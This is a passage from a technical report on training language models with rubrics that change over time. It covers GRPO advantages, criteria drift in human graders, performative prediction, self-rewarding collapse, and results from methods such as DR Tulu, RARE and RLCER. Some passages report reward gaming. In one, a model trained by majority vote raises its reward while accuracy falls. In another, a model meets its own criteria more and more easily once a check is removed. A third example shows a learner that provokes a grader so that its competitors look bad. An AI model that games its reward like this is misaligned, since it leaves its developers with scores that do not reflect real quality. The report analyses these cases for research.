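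Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did score both answers by the original rubric without the trap. Average quality rose for four of the five models and stayed the same for the fifth. Those scores came afterwards, so they did not affect which answer each model delivered. A small change would turn the cycle into selection. The model could score both answers by the new rubric and keep the better one, like the novelist who rereads two drafts on the same day.

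Removing a planted trap is also easier than working out what a sound rubric lacks, and Gallego accepts that real flaws are often subtler. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a model reviewed a hand-written checklist for ambiguities and gaps. It added requirements of its own, such as advice on how to fix problems, and the share of correct outputs that passed fell from 97% to 6%. An output had to meet every check, so the effects of extra checks multiply. If correct outputs met each of twelve new checks 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 7% would meet all twelve. The checklist still drifted towards the reviewing model's own standard when the number of checks stayed the same. Such drift would be easy to miss in a revision chain, because nobody rescores earlier drafts with the new checklist.

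### Between training steps

Many rubric-based training methods use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with DeepSeekMath. Once the grader has scored a group of answers to one prompt, each answer receives a number called its advantage, which *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines as follows:

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *r* is the answer's score, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores (*σ* is the square root of the average squared distance from *μ*). Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Every word of an answer gets the same advantage. A clipping rule discourages large changes in a single update.

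Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, so *σ* is about 0.224. The advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt. An answer about insulin never competes with an answer about sleep, even if the policy learns from both in the same step. The generation is the group of answers to one prompt, so different prompts can have different rubrics as long as the answers within each group share one.

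Changing the rubric between steps may make no difference to training. Suppose four answers score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a 10-point rubric, and someone adds a 10-point criterion that all four fully meet. They now score 12, 14, 16 and 18 out of 20. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.75 of the available points, although no answer has changed. The advantages stay the same, because subtracting the average cancels what the answers have in common, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale. They would also stay the same if every answer met half of the new criterion, or none of it.

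The result is different if the grader applies the new rubric to only the first two answers:

| Grading | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All four by the old rubric | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| All four by the new rubric | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| First two by the new rubric, last two by the old | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.90, 0.30, −0.90, 1.51 |

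With mixed grading, training would favour the second answer over the third, although the third is better by both rubrics. Like Brandon's plants on contaminated soil, the third answer does worse only because of the conditions it happened to meet.

Changing the rubric between steps avoids this problem. In one version of *RARE*, for example, prompts of the same type share a rubric, and a revision takes effect at the next training step, so the grader scores every answer in a group by the same rubric. Out-of-date scores aren't a problem in GRPO either, because the policy writes new answers at every step and they don't compete with old ones.

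Even when rival answers are graded by the same rubric, a new criterion can greatly redirect training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so scores of 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 give the same advantages as scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a bias towards questions that the model almost always answers correctly or almost always answers incorrectly. The division also gives minor criteria a lot of influence once the answers meet all the major ones. If the answers are equal except that half of them meet a new criterion, the advantages are 1 and −1 whether the criterion is worth 1% of the points or 50%.

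### After the model has written its answers

In the insulin example from Guan and colleagues, the model wrote new criteria after reading a group of answers and before learning from them. The other version of *RARE* follows the same order. The rubric depends on the answers, but the grader applies the same rubric to all of them, so the comparison meets Brandon's condition of a common environment.

The result may still differ from that under a fixed rubric. Suppose the existing rubric gives answer X 8 points and answer Y 7. A third answer in the group discusses insulin pens, which prompts the model to add a criterion about pens worth 5 points. Y meets it and X does not, so Y now leads by 12 to 8. If the policy had not happened to write the third answer, X would have won. Under a fixed rubric, a third answer can change the group's average but cannot reverse the order of the other two.

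People can also write a standard to suit a favourite, much as the playwright turned a comedy into a tragedy to suit one scene, and still apply it equally to every rival. Brandon's condition allows this because it concerns whether the rivals face the same conditions, not where those conditions came from.

There are also good reasons to write criteria late. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares several attempts at a task to find faults in the rubric. In its example, a user wants a column of totals on one sheet of a sales workbook and no changes to the other sheets. One attempt uses formulas, another pastes in the correct numbers, and a third uses formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet. The rubric requires a column labelled "Total", correct sums and no changes elsewhere, so the first two attempts get the same score, although only the formulas will update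 when the sales figures change. The rubric also leaves unclear whether restyling a heading counts as a change. Both faults are much easier to notice when the three attempts are compared.

When the system stores the attempts and regrades them with the repaired rubric, any change in their scores comes from the repair or from an inconsistent grader, not from new attempts. Evolutionary programs use the same precaution when they rescore old candidates after the standard changes.

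Comparing attempts is less useful for finding a fault they all share. If all three had left out the same month's sales, there would be no difference to notice. Hasanbeig and colleagues had reviewer agents check 19 repairs that the system made after comparing attempts by three families of models. The agents judged that 11 were improvements, 4 were neutral and 4 made things worse, including cases where the new rubric accepted a mistake that all the models had made. But the models sometimes agreed on a correct answer when the official one was wrong. The agents found errors in the benchmark's reference solution for 11 of the tasks.

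### Between rounds of training

Developers can also keep the same rubric for a whole round of training and replace it before the next. Some methods apply a single list of general principles, which Shan and Shao call a constitution, to every prompt. Replacing the list changes the standard for all prompts at once.

Within a round, the arrangement is close to the ordinary generational algorithm. Rivals share the same standard at every training step, so scores from the first and third weeks are roughly comparable. The standard changes when the new principles take effect. If the next round starts from the model the last one produced, that model will bring habits it learned under the old principles, just as the 15 ideas of type A carried over into a round that disfavoured them.

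Candidate answers influence the new standard if developers add a principle after reading the worst of them, but not if they add it because of a new law. The influence is more direct in self-rewarding models, which judge their own answers and change how they judge from one round to the next.

### Graders who change their criteria as they grade

Answers graded with the same rubric throughout a round may still be held to different standards, because a grader has to interpret the rubric. People often discover what they want from an answer only by grading some. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine professionals with experience building language-model products use a tool for writing and testing criteria. The usual task was to judge how well a model had picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets.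 Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria.

Two of them, for example, had the criterion that the names the model picked out should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with a single exception. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most of the names to be proper nouns. An output with two proper nouns out of three would therefore fail if they read it early and pass if they read it late. This is the same distortion as in the table of advantages, where half of the group was graded by the old rubric and half by the new one, except that here the wording of the criterion might never change.

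Participants restored a common standard in two ways. Several changed earlier grades to fit their new criteria. One twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. The second method makes the comparison fair, but by a standard the grader no longer believes in.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people graded for longer than the 40 minutes the participants had, because the criteria changed in response to the model's outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different ones. They compare this to a court, which never finishes working out its standards because new cases keep arriving. They also note that teachers revise their rubrics as they see common mistakes, and then regrade. The study was small and relied on interviews and observation, so it is hard to tell how often criteria drift reverses the order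 of two answers. But it casts doubt on whether developers can write a complete rubric before seeing any output.

Later work has tried to build tools around this finding. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, a scoring tool that derives criteria from the material itself. Its designers wanted the criteria to combine into rules that cover every input, not just the examples they came from. If the rules do this, the user can discover criteria gradually and still apply them to the whole set at the end.

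Raters can be inconsistent without changing their criteria. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without knowing it would come up again. The two ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. But the average rose by just 0.44 points out of 10, which may have been chance, and the weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

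Despite the paper's title, this looks more like ordinary inconsistency than a steady change of standard. It does not contradict the finding of criteria drift, because the questionnaire listed eight qualities to rate and the researchers could not add their own. Inconsistency also matters when people compare ratings from different dates. Zhang and colleagues used the first set of ratings to tune a system for choosing AI-generated ideas, and the ideas it chose scored 0.29 points higher the second time. The repeated idea's score had risen by more than that although its text had not changed, so the apparent improvement could have come from more generous ratings.

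A frozen grader model's standards will not drift partway through a batch, but it may not follow the rubric closely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations, each with a model's response, and reversed the meaning of the criteria while leaving the responses unchanged. A grader that followed the rubric would have reversed its verdict every time, but the verdict changed in only 16.8% of the cases involving the model Gemma and 32.2% of those involving LLaMA. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, and errors that remained after a check by hand may explain some of the failures. Even so, the result suggests that a rubric's wording can change substantially while the standard actually applied to the answers changes much less.

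### The four assumptions compared

The table below shows whether the generational algorithm's assumptions hold at each point, provided that the grader applies every rubric consistently. In all four cases, developers can make scores from different times comparable again by storing old answers and rescoring them with the current rubric.

| When the rubric changes | Rivals share a standard | The standard stays put between generations | The candidates do not set the standard | Scores from different times can be compared |
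|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a revision chain | Fails, unless someone scores the drafts together | Fails | Fails if a draft or its critique prompts the change | Fails |
| Between training steps | Holds within each response group | Fails | Fails if earlier answers prompt the change | Fails |
| After the model has written its answers, before the update | Holds if the grader applies the final rubric to the whole group | Fails | Fails | Fails |
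| Between rounds of training | Holds within each response group | Holds within a round, fails between rounds | Fails if earlier answers prompt the change | Holds within a round, fails between rounds |

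## What can selection guarantee when the criteria respond to the candidates?

Answers can be compared fairly within each training step, even if the next step uses a different rubric. But a series of fair comparisons can still produce no overall progress, as in the example of the thirty ideas, where the second round undid the first. In simple cases we can calculate the combined effect of the steps, which depends on whether the criteria merely change or change in response to the candidates.

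### Adding up the scores

Suppose that a model gives each possible answer a probability *p*. At each step, training multiplies this probability by exp(*ηs*), where *s* is the answer's score, *η* is the step size, and exp(*x*) means the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power *x*. Training then divides all the probabilities by their sum, *Z*, so that they add up to 1 again:

new *p* = old *p* × exp(*ηs*) / *Z*

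Multiplying by exp(*ηs*₁) and then by exp(*ηs*₂) is the same as multiplying once by exp(*η*(*s*₁ + *s*₂)). The divisor is the same for every answer, so it does not affect their ratios. After any number of steps, an answer that began with probability *p*₀ and whose scores add up to *S* therefore has the probability

*p* = *p*₀ × exp(*ηS*) / *Z*

where *Z* again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the total matters, and the order of the criteria makes no difference. A long series of changing criteria has the same effect as one round of selection by their sum.

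For example, let two answers start at 50% each, and let *η* be ln 2, so that a score of 1 doubles an answer's weight.

| Step | Scores | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first answer has a total of 2 and the second a total of 1, so the first ends up twice as likely. The criteria reversed at every step, but selection had a lasting effect because the reversals did not fully cancel. On this model, Campbell's demand for consistent criteria is stricter than it needs to be. The criteria can contradict each other from one step to the next as long as one answer's lead in the total keeps growing. It helps that the update never discards an answer, so one that has become unlikely can recover, whereas the novelist who threw away the first draft in the spring cannot bring it back in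 the summer.

The formula also describes, in idealised form, how developers train language models. Reinforcement learning often penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the known result that the best policy under such a penalty is the starting policy multiplied by exp(reward ÷ penalty strength). In practice, developers move the policy only part of the way there before collecting new answers.

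The update has the same form as the replicator dynamics, with exp(*ηs*) as the number of offspring. Computer scientists call this family of rules multiplicative weights. As *Game changing mutation* explains, Chastain and colleagues showed in 2014 that multiplicative weights correspond to sexual reproduction under weak selection, where variants differ only slightly in fitness. A gene variant's success depends on which variants of other genes it occurs with, so the criteria for selecting it change as the population evolves.

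*Game changing mutation* also points out that Chastain and colleagues did not show that the process settles or that fitness keeps rising, and that in the regime they studied the rule does not approximate the replicator dynamics. The match is exact if fitness means exp(*ηs*), but looser if it means the payoff itself. *Making the most of potential* describes a version that multiplies each share by 1 + *η* × payoff, which becomes the replicator equation only as *η* grows without limit.

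### Nearly as good as the best fixed answer

Online learning theorists judge a method by its regret, which is the total score of the best single answer, chosen in hindsight, minus the method's expected total score. In the three-step example, the model's expected scores were 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to about 1.33. The first answer would have scored 2 in total, so the regret is about 0.67.

For *N* answers that start out equally likely, scores between 0 and 1, and *T* steps, the exponential update guarantees that

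regret ≤ (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8

The proof compares a lower and an upper limit on the product of the divisors *Z* from all the steps. The product is at least exp(*η* × best total)/*N*, because the best answer alone contributes that much. It is at most exp(*η* × the method's total + *η*²*T*/8), by a standard inequality. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound.

With the best choice of *η*, the bound becomes the square root of (*T* ln *N*)/2. For 16 answers and 10,000 steps, this is about 118 points, or 0.012 per step. The bound would hold even if an opponent wrote 10,000 different rubrics in advance to cause as much trouble as possible.

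Doing as well as the best fixed answer may still mean doing poorly. If the criteria alternate between brevity and detail, a brief answer and a detailed one each earn half the points. A method with no regret may also earn only half the points, although a writer who switched at the right times could earn them all.

### When another choice would have met other criteria

The bound still holds if the opponent reacts to the method's choices, because the proof works for any sequence of scores. But the comparison with the best fixed answer then loses much of its meaning. As Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) explain in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, regret is calculated by scoring the fixed answer under the criteria that the method's own choices provoked. If the method had given the fixed answer from the start, it would have faced other criteria.

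A writer could exploit this. Suppose a certain kind of draft annoys an editor so much that the editor will fail anything submitted the next day. A writer who submits such a draft every day always fails, but has almost no regret, because after the first day any other draft would have failed too. Arora and colleagues say such a method is only learning to "make its competitors look bad".

They instead propose policy regret, which compares the method's result with what it would have earned by making the best fixed choice every time, with the opponent reacting to that choice. When the criteria are set in advance, the two kinds of regret are the same.

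The guarantees a method can give about policy regret depend on how far back the opponent's memory goes. Arora and colleagues prove that if the memory has no limit, no method can guarantee that policy regret will grow more slowly than the number of rounds. An opponent that responds only to the first choice is enough to prove this. Suppose a method has some chance of opening with choice A. The opponent can make every choice in every later round fail if the first choice was A, and succeed otherwise. Over 1,000 rounds, a method that opens with A half the time will fail about 500 times on average, while one that always chose B would never have failed. Ordinary regret is zero, because all choices do equally well after the first round.

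The opponent in the proof is extreme, but an early choice can have lasting effects in creative work too, as when the dark opening scene led the playwright to turn a comedy into a tragedy.

If the opponent remembers only the last *m* choices, the learner can limit its policy regret by repeating one choice for a batch of rounds longer than *m* and learning only from the batch's average result. The opponent's reaction to choices from earlier batches affects at most the first *m* rounds of each batch. For a learner that picks from a fixed list and sees only the result of its own pick, Arora and colleagues obtain policy regret that grows as *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds, whereas ordinary regret grows roughly as the square root of *T*. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds. The average policy regret per round still shrinks towards zero.

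An evolving rubric has a short memory if a model writes it from scratch using the last few batches of answers, and a long memory if criteria prompted by early answers stay permanently. Early answers can also influence the rubric indefinitely if the rubric generator edits the existing version, even if it reads only the latest batch.

### When retraining settles

Regret bounds hold however the criteria react, but stronger results are possible if the reaction is gradual. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. For example, a bank's model predicts that a customer may default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains the model on the new data, the data will shift again.

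Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

- *ε* (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the world, meaning the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- *γ* (gamma) measures how sharply the loss, or penalty for error, curves upwards around its lowest point. A high value means that the data single out one best model clearly.
- *β* (beta) limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.

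Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same model from every starting point. Perdomo and colleagues call that model performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

Suppose a grader's ideal answer length is 200 words plus half the current length, and each round of training makes the answers exactly that long. If the loss is the squared distance from the ideal, *γ* and *β* are equal, so *ε* has to be below 1, and here it is 0.5. Answers that start at 100 words go to 250, then 325, then about 363, and approach 400. If the ideal were 200 words plus 1.2 times the current length, answers that start at 100 words would go to 320, then 584, then 901, and keep growing.

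This is one formal answer to how far criteria can respond to candidates. In this example, the ideal can move by 99 words for every 100 that the answers move and the process will still settle, though slowly, whereas Campbell thought the change had to be trivial. The process is closer to a revision chain than to selection, since there is one model at a time and each fully meets the standard that the last one produced. The condition therefore shows when a revision chain with reactive criteria can settle.

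A gradual response is essential. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single number between 0 and 1. The correct value is 1 whenever the model is below one half, and 0 otherwise, so retraining switches the model between 1 and 0 forever. A grader who asks for more detail whenever answers are short, and for brevity whenever they are long, could cause the same endless reversal.

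Fixing part of the standard relaxes the condition. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if a share *α* of the data does not react to the model, the requirement becomes *ε* < *γ*/((1 − *α*)*β*). In the example with runaway length, suppose that half the grading uses a fixed ideal of 300 words. The combined ideal is then 250 words plus 0.6 times the current length, and the answers settle at 625 words. A fixed outside standard can therefore stop the runaway even if it determines only part of the grade, although the answers end up more than twice as long as the fixed ideal.

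### Stable is not the same as good

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might do better on the data that it would produce itself. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it does best when each model is judged on the data it would produce. The distinction between stability and optimality closely parallels the one between regret, which compares alternatives while holding the world's reaction fixed, and policy regret, which accounts for how the world would react to each alternative.

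A stable model can be far from the optimal one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the loss, including the world's reaction to the model, is (*γ*/2 − *εβ*) times the square of the model's parameter. With *γ* = *β* = 1 and *ε* = 0.75, this is −0.25 times the square. Retraining converges because 0.75 is below 1, but it converges to zero, where the loss is highest. A parameter of 2 would have a loss of −1. Perdomo and colleagues do prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2*Lε*/*γ* of each other, where *L* limits how much the loss depends on the data. A weak reaction therefore both makes retraining settle and keeps the result close to the best model.

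*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when *εβ*/*γ* is slightly above the threshold of 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by switching alone. Computer scientists know of no efficient general method for finding Nash equilibria. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and a linear reaction, although some individual cases are easy.

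Mixing several models avoids this difficulty. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that if a method has low regret, a random choice among all the models it has produced is approximately stable, however the world reacts. In the example that flips between 0 and 1, training on all the past data instead of only the latest brings the models close to one half, which happens to be optimal there. In general, the mixture is only guaranteed to be approximately stable, and it may do worse than a model that would have prompted a different reaction.

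Similar results exist for reinforcement learning, where a policy can change both its rewards and the situations it meets next. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that repeated training converges to a stable policy if rewards and situations both respond smoothly to how often the policy takes each action in each state. A regularising term added to the objective supplies the curvature that *γ* measures in the original theorem. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on its own previous state as well as on the current policy, which is closer to a rubric that accumulates criteria. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for converging to stable policies that are not optimal.

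### When the model is its own standard

In some self-rewarding methods, the model's own outputs are the only source of the reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that rewards each answer with the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. With *η* = 1, the exponential update squares each probability and divides it by the sum of the squares. If two answers start at 51% and 49%, the first has more than 99% after seven updates.

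Fu and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, such a model will put nearly all its probability on its favourite answer for most prompts. The influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of samples per round. A single round does not guarantee this. In the worst case, a model whose favourite answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 can still fail on a substantial share of prompts after one round of about 1,000 samples.

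Despite the paper's title, this guarantees only that the model is confident in its answer, which may be wrong. A model that is 99% sure of the wrong storage temperature for insulin would count as a success. The proof also assumes that the model's confidence in its top answer never falls below a fixed minimum.

He and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for majority voting, where the model samples several answers and rewards those that match the most common one. Suppose a wrong answer has 40% of the probability, the right one has 35%, and the rest is spread over others. If each update doubles the wrong answer's weight relative to the others, it has 91% after four updates and the right one has 5%. He and colleagues prove that the policy converges to its initial majority answer if that answer remains the most common and each update raises its share. The criteria come entirely from the candidates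 but are consistent, since the same answer wins every time. This consistency lets selection accumulate, but it does not make the outcome better than the criteria.

The theory fits the results of an experiment in which He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. On 22 of the problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. On larger sets of problems, training by majority vote at first did about as well as training on known answers, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising.

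Making a model explore more may not correct a wrong majority. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies a reward for agreement combined with a pull towards giving all answers equal probability, which works like mutation in biology. With ten possible answers, the policy almost always converges on the answer that was most probable at the start if the strength of the pull is below 0.1. Above about 0.28, it always spreads evenly across the answers. In between, the outcome depends on the starting point.

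Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their ranking. It can keep the right answer available, but moving it ahead of a higher-ranked wrong answer requires a signal that treats right and wrong answers differently, such as the result from a program that checks them.

### What does not carry over to large networks

The formula for total scores assumes that training can change the probability of each answer separately. In a large neural network, all answers share the same parameters, so rewarding an answer about insulin can change how the model writes about sleep. Ding (2026) shows in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that this sharing can reverse the conclusions from a single problem. In Ding's model of majority voting, the parameters specific to one problem receive only that problem's share of the training signal, while a shared parameter,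 such as a general preference for one answer, receives the signal from every problem.

When there are many problems, the model gives them all the same answer, because the shared preference has more time to take over. With few problems, the model settles on the answer it favours for each one before the shared preference can grow. In one set of simulations, the switch to a single answer came at about 536 problems. Halving the strength of the shared parameter's influence slightly more than quadruples that number.

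Three features of practical training also interfere with adding up scores:

- **Rescaling within groups.** Suppose two answers score 1 and 0 at one step and 0 and 0.1 at the next. The totals are 1 and 0.1, so the first answer should come out well ahead. But if the two form a group, GRPO turns the scores into advantages of 1 and −1, and then −1 and 1, which cancel out. Selection then depends more on how often an answer wins than on how much it wins by.
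- **Small samples.** The formula updates every possible answer at every step, while training scores only the answers it samples. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from about 85% of groups of 16.
- **Clipping.** A limit on how far each update can go may give a slightly better answer and a much better one the same increase, so the sizes of their scores no longer add up.

Rescaling also changes how much exploration a model needs. Hwang and Hwang calculate that in groups of eight, a bonus for rare answers needs a strength of about 0.51 to prevent collapse if training adds it before dividing by the standard deviation. If training adds it afterwards, it needs two to three times that strength. Their experiment with a small language model on 128 mathematics problems agreed with both figures. With the bonus added before the division, the model still produced at least one correct answer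 in 32 samples for 71% of the problems, compared with 56% without the bonus. But a single sample was correct less often, 37% of the time instead of 48%.

The condition *ε* < *γ*/*β* is also hard to apply to a language model. Neural networks generally lack the single, clearly curved minimum that *γ* describes. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) reports that the original argument for reinforcement learning fails even for linear models, because the regularised objective loses its curvature, so it uses a different proof. It is also unclear how to measure a change in the model, since two networks with very different parameters can give the same answers. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore measures how the world reacts to changes in a network's predictions instead of its parameters.

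Ding tested how well the theory of shared parameters predicts the behaviour of a real network, a small transformer that learned to compare sums of digits by majority vote. Removing the shared preference from the network prevented collapse entirely, and putting it back made the network collapse again. Measurements made before training correctly predicted in 71% of cases whether collapse was more likely than not. In almost all the errors, the network collapsed more often than the theory predicted.

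## Do models improve when they revise their own rubrics?

In the main training experiments since late 2025, language models usually scored higher when their rubrics changed during training than when the rubrics stayed fixed. Most gains were between one and four points out of 100. In every experiment, part of the grading stayed outside the trained model's control, and in two, a different model wrote the criteria.

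This report has already discussed *DR Tulu*, *RARE* and the EvoRubric method of Guan and colleagues. RLCER, the method in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, adds criteria for good reasoning to training on mathematics problems. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained one model in alternating phases to answer questions and to write rubrics.

| Method | Who writes the criteria | What the trained model cannot change | Compared with | Gain in points |
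|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1 | The initial criteria, the writer and the grader | Training on the initial criteria alone | Up to 2 |
| RARE | GPT-5.4 | The writer and the grader | A fixed rubric for each request | 3.8 |
| RLCER | The trained model | The correct answers and the verifier | Training on correct answers alone | 0.9 (4B), 1.3 (8B) |
| EvoLM | The trained model | The judge | Rubrics from an untrained copy of the model | 1.8 (8B) |
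| EvoRubric | The trained model | The base criteria, the verifier and the grader | A fixed rubric for each question | 3.4 (8B), 2.1 (14B) |

The labels 4B, 8B and 14B give the size of the trained model in billions of parameters. The experiments used different tasks and benchmarks, so a larger gain does not mean a better method.

### Another model writes the criteria

DR Tulu answers research questions by searching for sources and writing a report. Before training, its developers ran a web search for each question and gave the results to GPT-4.1, which wrote a first set of criteria. Those criteria stay in the rubric throughout. Each training step then has four parts:

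1. The policy searches for sources and writes several answers to a question.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the search results behind them and the current rubric. It writes criteria for strengths that the rubric misses, and penalties for bad habits such as copying sources word for word.
3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and the policy learns from the totals.
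4. The program drops any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps those at the top.

The added criteria therefore undergo a kind of selection, much like Hillis's tests for sorting networks. Hillis rewarded tests that the networks failed, whereas DR Tulu's rule favours criteria that split the answers. It discards criteria that every answer fails or every answer meets, which helps to prevent disengagement. But a criterion's rank does not depend on how much it matters. If one answer in eight recommends a dangerous dose, scores on a criterion that forbids this have a standard deviation of 0.33. A criterion about headings that half of the answers meet ranks higher, because its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5.

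GPT-4.1 can write useful criteria partly because it has the other answers and the results of their searches, which the policy lacked when it wrote each answer. Such information helps even when the rubric never changes. *DR Tulu* reports a test of fixed rubrics in which a model that averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks was trained for 500 steps. The average rose to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, to 55.6 with criteria written without a search, and to 56.7 with criteria based on a search.

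In a longer comparison, models trained on the initial criteria alone scored up to 2 points lower than models whose rubrics also evolved, and the gap widened as training went on. The full training run raised the average score by 11.7 points, from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the rise probably came from training with rubrics rather than from revising them.

The method also worked when a weaker model wrote and applied the criteria. When Qwen3-8B, the small open model from which DR Tulu was built, replaced both GPT models, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3 instead of 59.6. This is close to a model revising its own rubric, except that the copy of Qwen3-8B used for the criteria was not trained along with the policy.

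RARE changes less of the rubric at a time. In its main experiment, a 4B model writes eight video scripts for each request. GPT-5.4 can then replace up to three criteria, but only ones on which all eight scripts got full marks. In one case, all eight scripts contained the elements the user had requested, so GPT-5.4 replaced the criterion for including them with one about whether the plot explains its events. A script whose final reveal explained the earlier clues got full marks on the new criterion, while one that called its ghost a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained got none.

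The untrained model scored 63.66 on a fixed set of twelve quality measures. Training with a fixed rubric for each request raised the score to 71.98, and training with a single fixed rubric for each type of video raised it to 72.81. RARE reached 75.80 when the new criteria targeted flaws and 73.96 when they described desirable qualities. Its best score was therefore about 3 points above the best fixed rubric's, and 3.8 above that of the fixed rubrics for each request.

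A smaller experiment in *RARE* isolates the effect of one revision. For each type of video, the researchers took a partly trained model and continued its training twice, once with the old shared rubric and once with a revised one. Both runs used the same data in the same order, with the same random state. The models trained with the revised rubric were ahead by an average of 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20.

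At the end of training, 90% of newly written scripts still got full marks on the criteria that RARE had replaced, even though meeting them was no longer rewarded. The policy did not necessarily forget the requirements that the other 10% missed. RARE replaces a criterion only after eight scripts in a row have met it, and some groups of eight will have met it by luck.

Revision can also do harm. With DR Tulu's method adapted to script writing, the model averaged 70.37, lower than with either kind of fixed rubric. An adapted version of another revision method, Meta Policy Optimization, scored 71.61. DR Tulu's method may have done poorly because script writing involves no searches, so the rubric writer had no newly found facts to draw on. Another possible reason is that ranking criteria by how well they separate the answers can push out useful ones, whereas RARE keeps every criterion that still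 separates the scripts.

### Known answers check the criteria

In RLCER, the model being trained writes its own criteria. It makes several attempts at a mathematics problem, each with written reasoning and a final answer. The same model is then given a different prompt, reads the reasoning and proposes criteria for judging it, such as avoiding tangents. A separate frozen model, the verifier, checks which attempts meet each criterion.

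A criterion counts only if the correlation between meeting it and getting the right answer is above 0.2. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct. If three of the correct attempts and one of the wrong ones meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion counts. If two of each meet it, the correlation is zero and the criterion doesn't count. The model receives a higher reward for writing rubrics when a larger share of its criteria pass this test.

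When there are few attempts, a criterion can easily pass the test by chance. In the same example, a criterion unrelated to correctness that four of the eight attempts meet would pass about 24% of the time.

The way RLCER combines the rewards is a stronger safeguard. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the score for the reasoning adds between 0 and 1, so correct answers total between 1 and 2 and wrong ones between −1 and 0. However poor the model's criteria are, they can change the ranking only among correct answers or among wrong ones.

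Across seven benchmarks, RLCER averaged 48.3 with the 8B model, compared with 46.9 for training on correct answers alone. With the 4B model, it averaged 42.9 compared with 42.1. It did slightly worse on one benchmark at each model size.

This comparison includes no fixed rubric, so it tests the value of adding criteria for reasoning more than that of revising them. A further experiment comes closer to testing revision: the researchers stopped rewarding the 8B model for writing criteria that pass the test. Its final accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was lower than with the full training. The correlation between criteria and correct answers stayed flat, whereas it had risen during the full training, and the model met its own criteria more and more easily.

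*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* also reports that accuracy improved when the model's rewards came only from its own criteria, not from correct answers, while random rewards brought no improvement. But RLCER uses known answers to decide which criteria are valid, so this result does not show that a model can improve without known answers.

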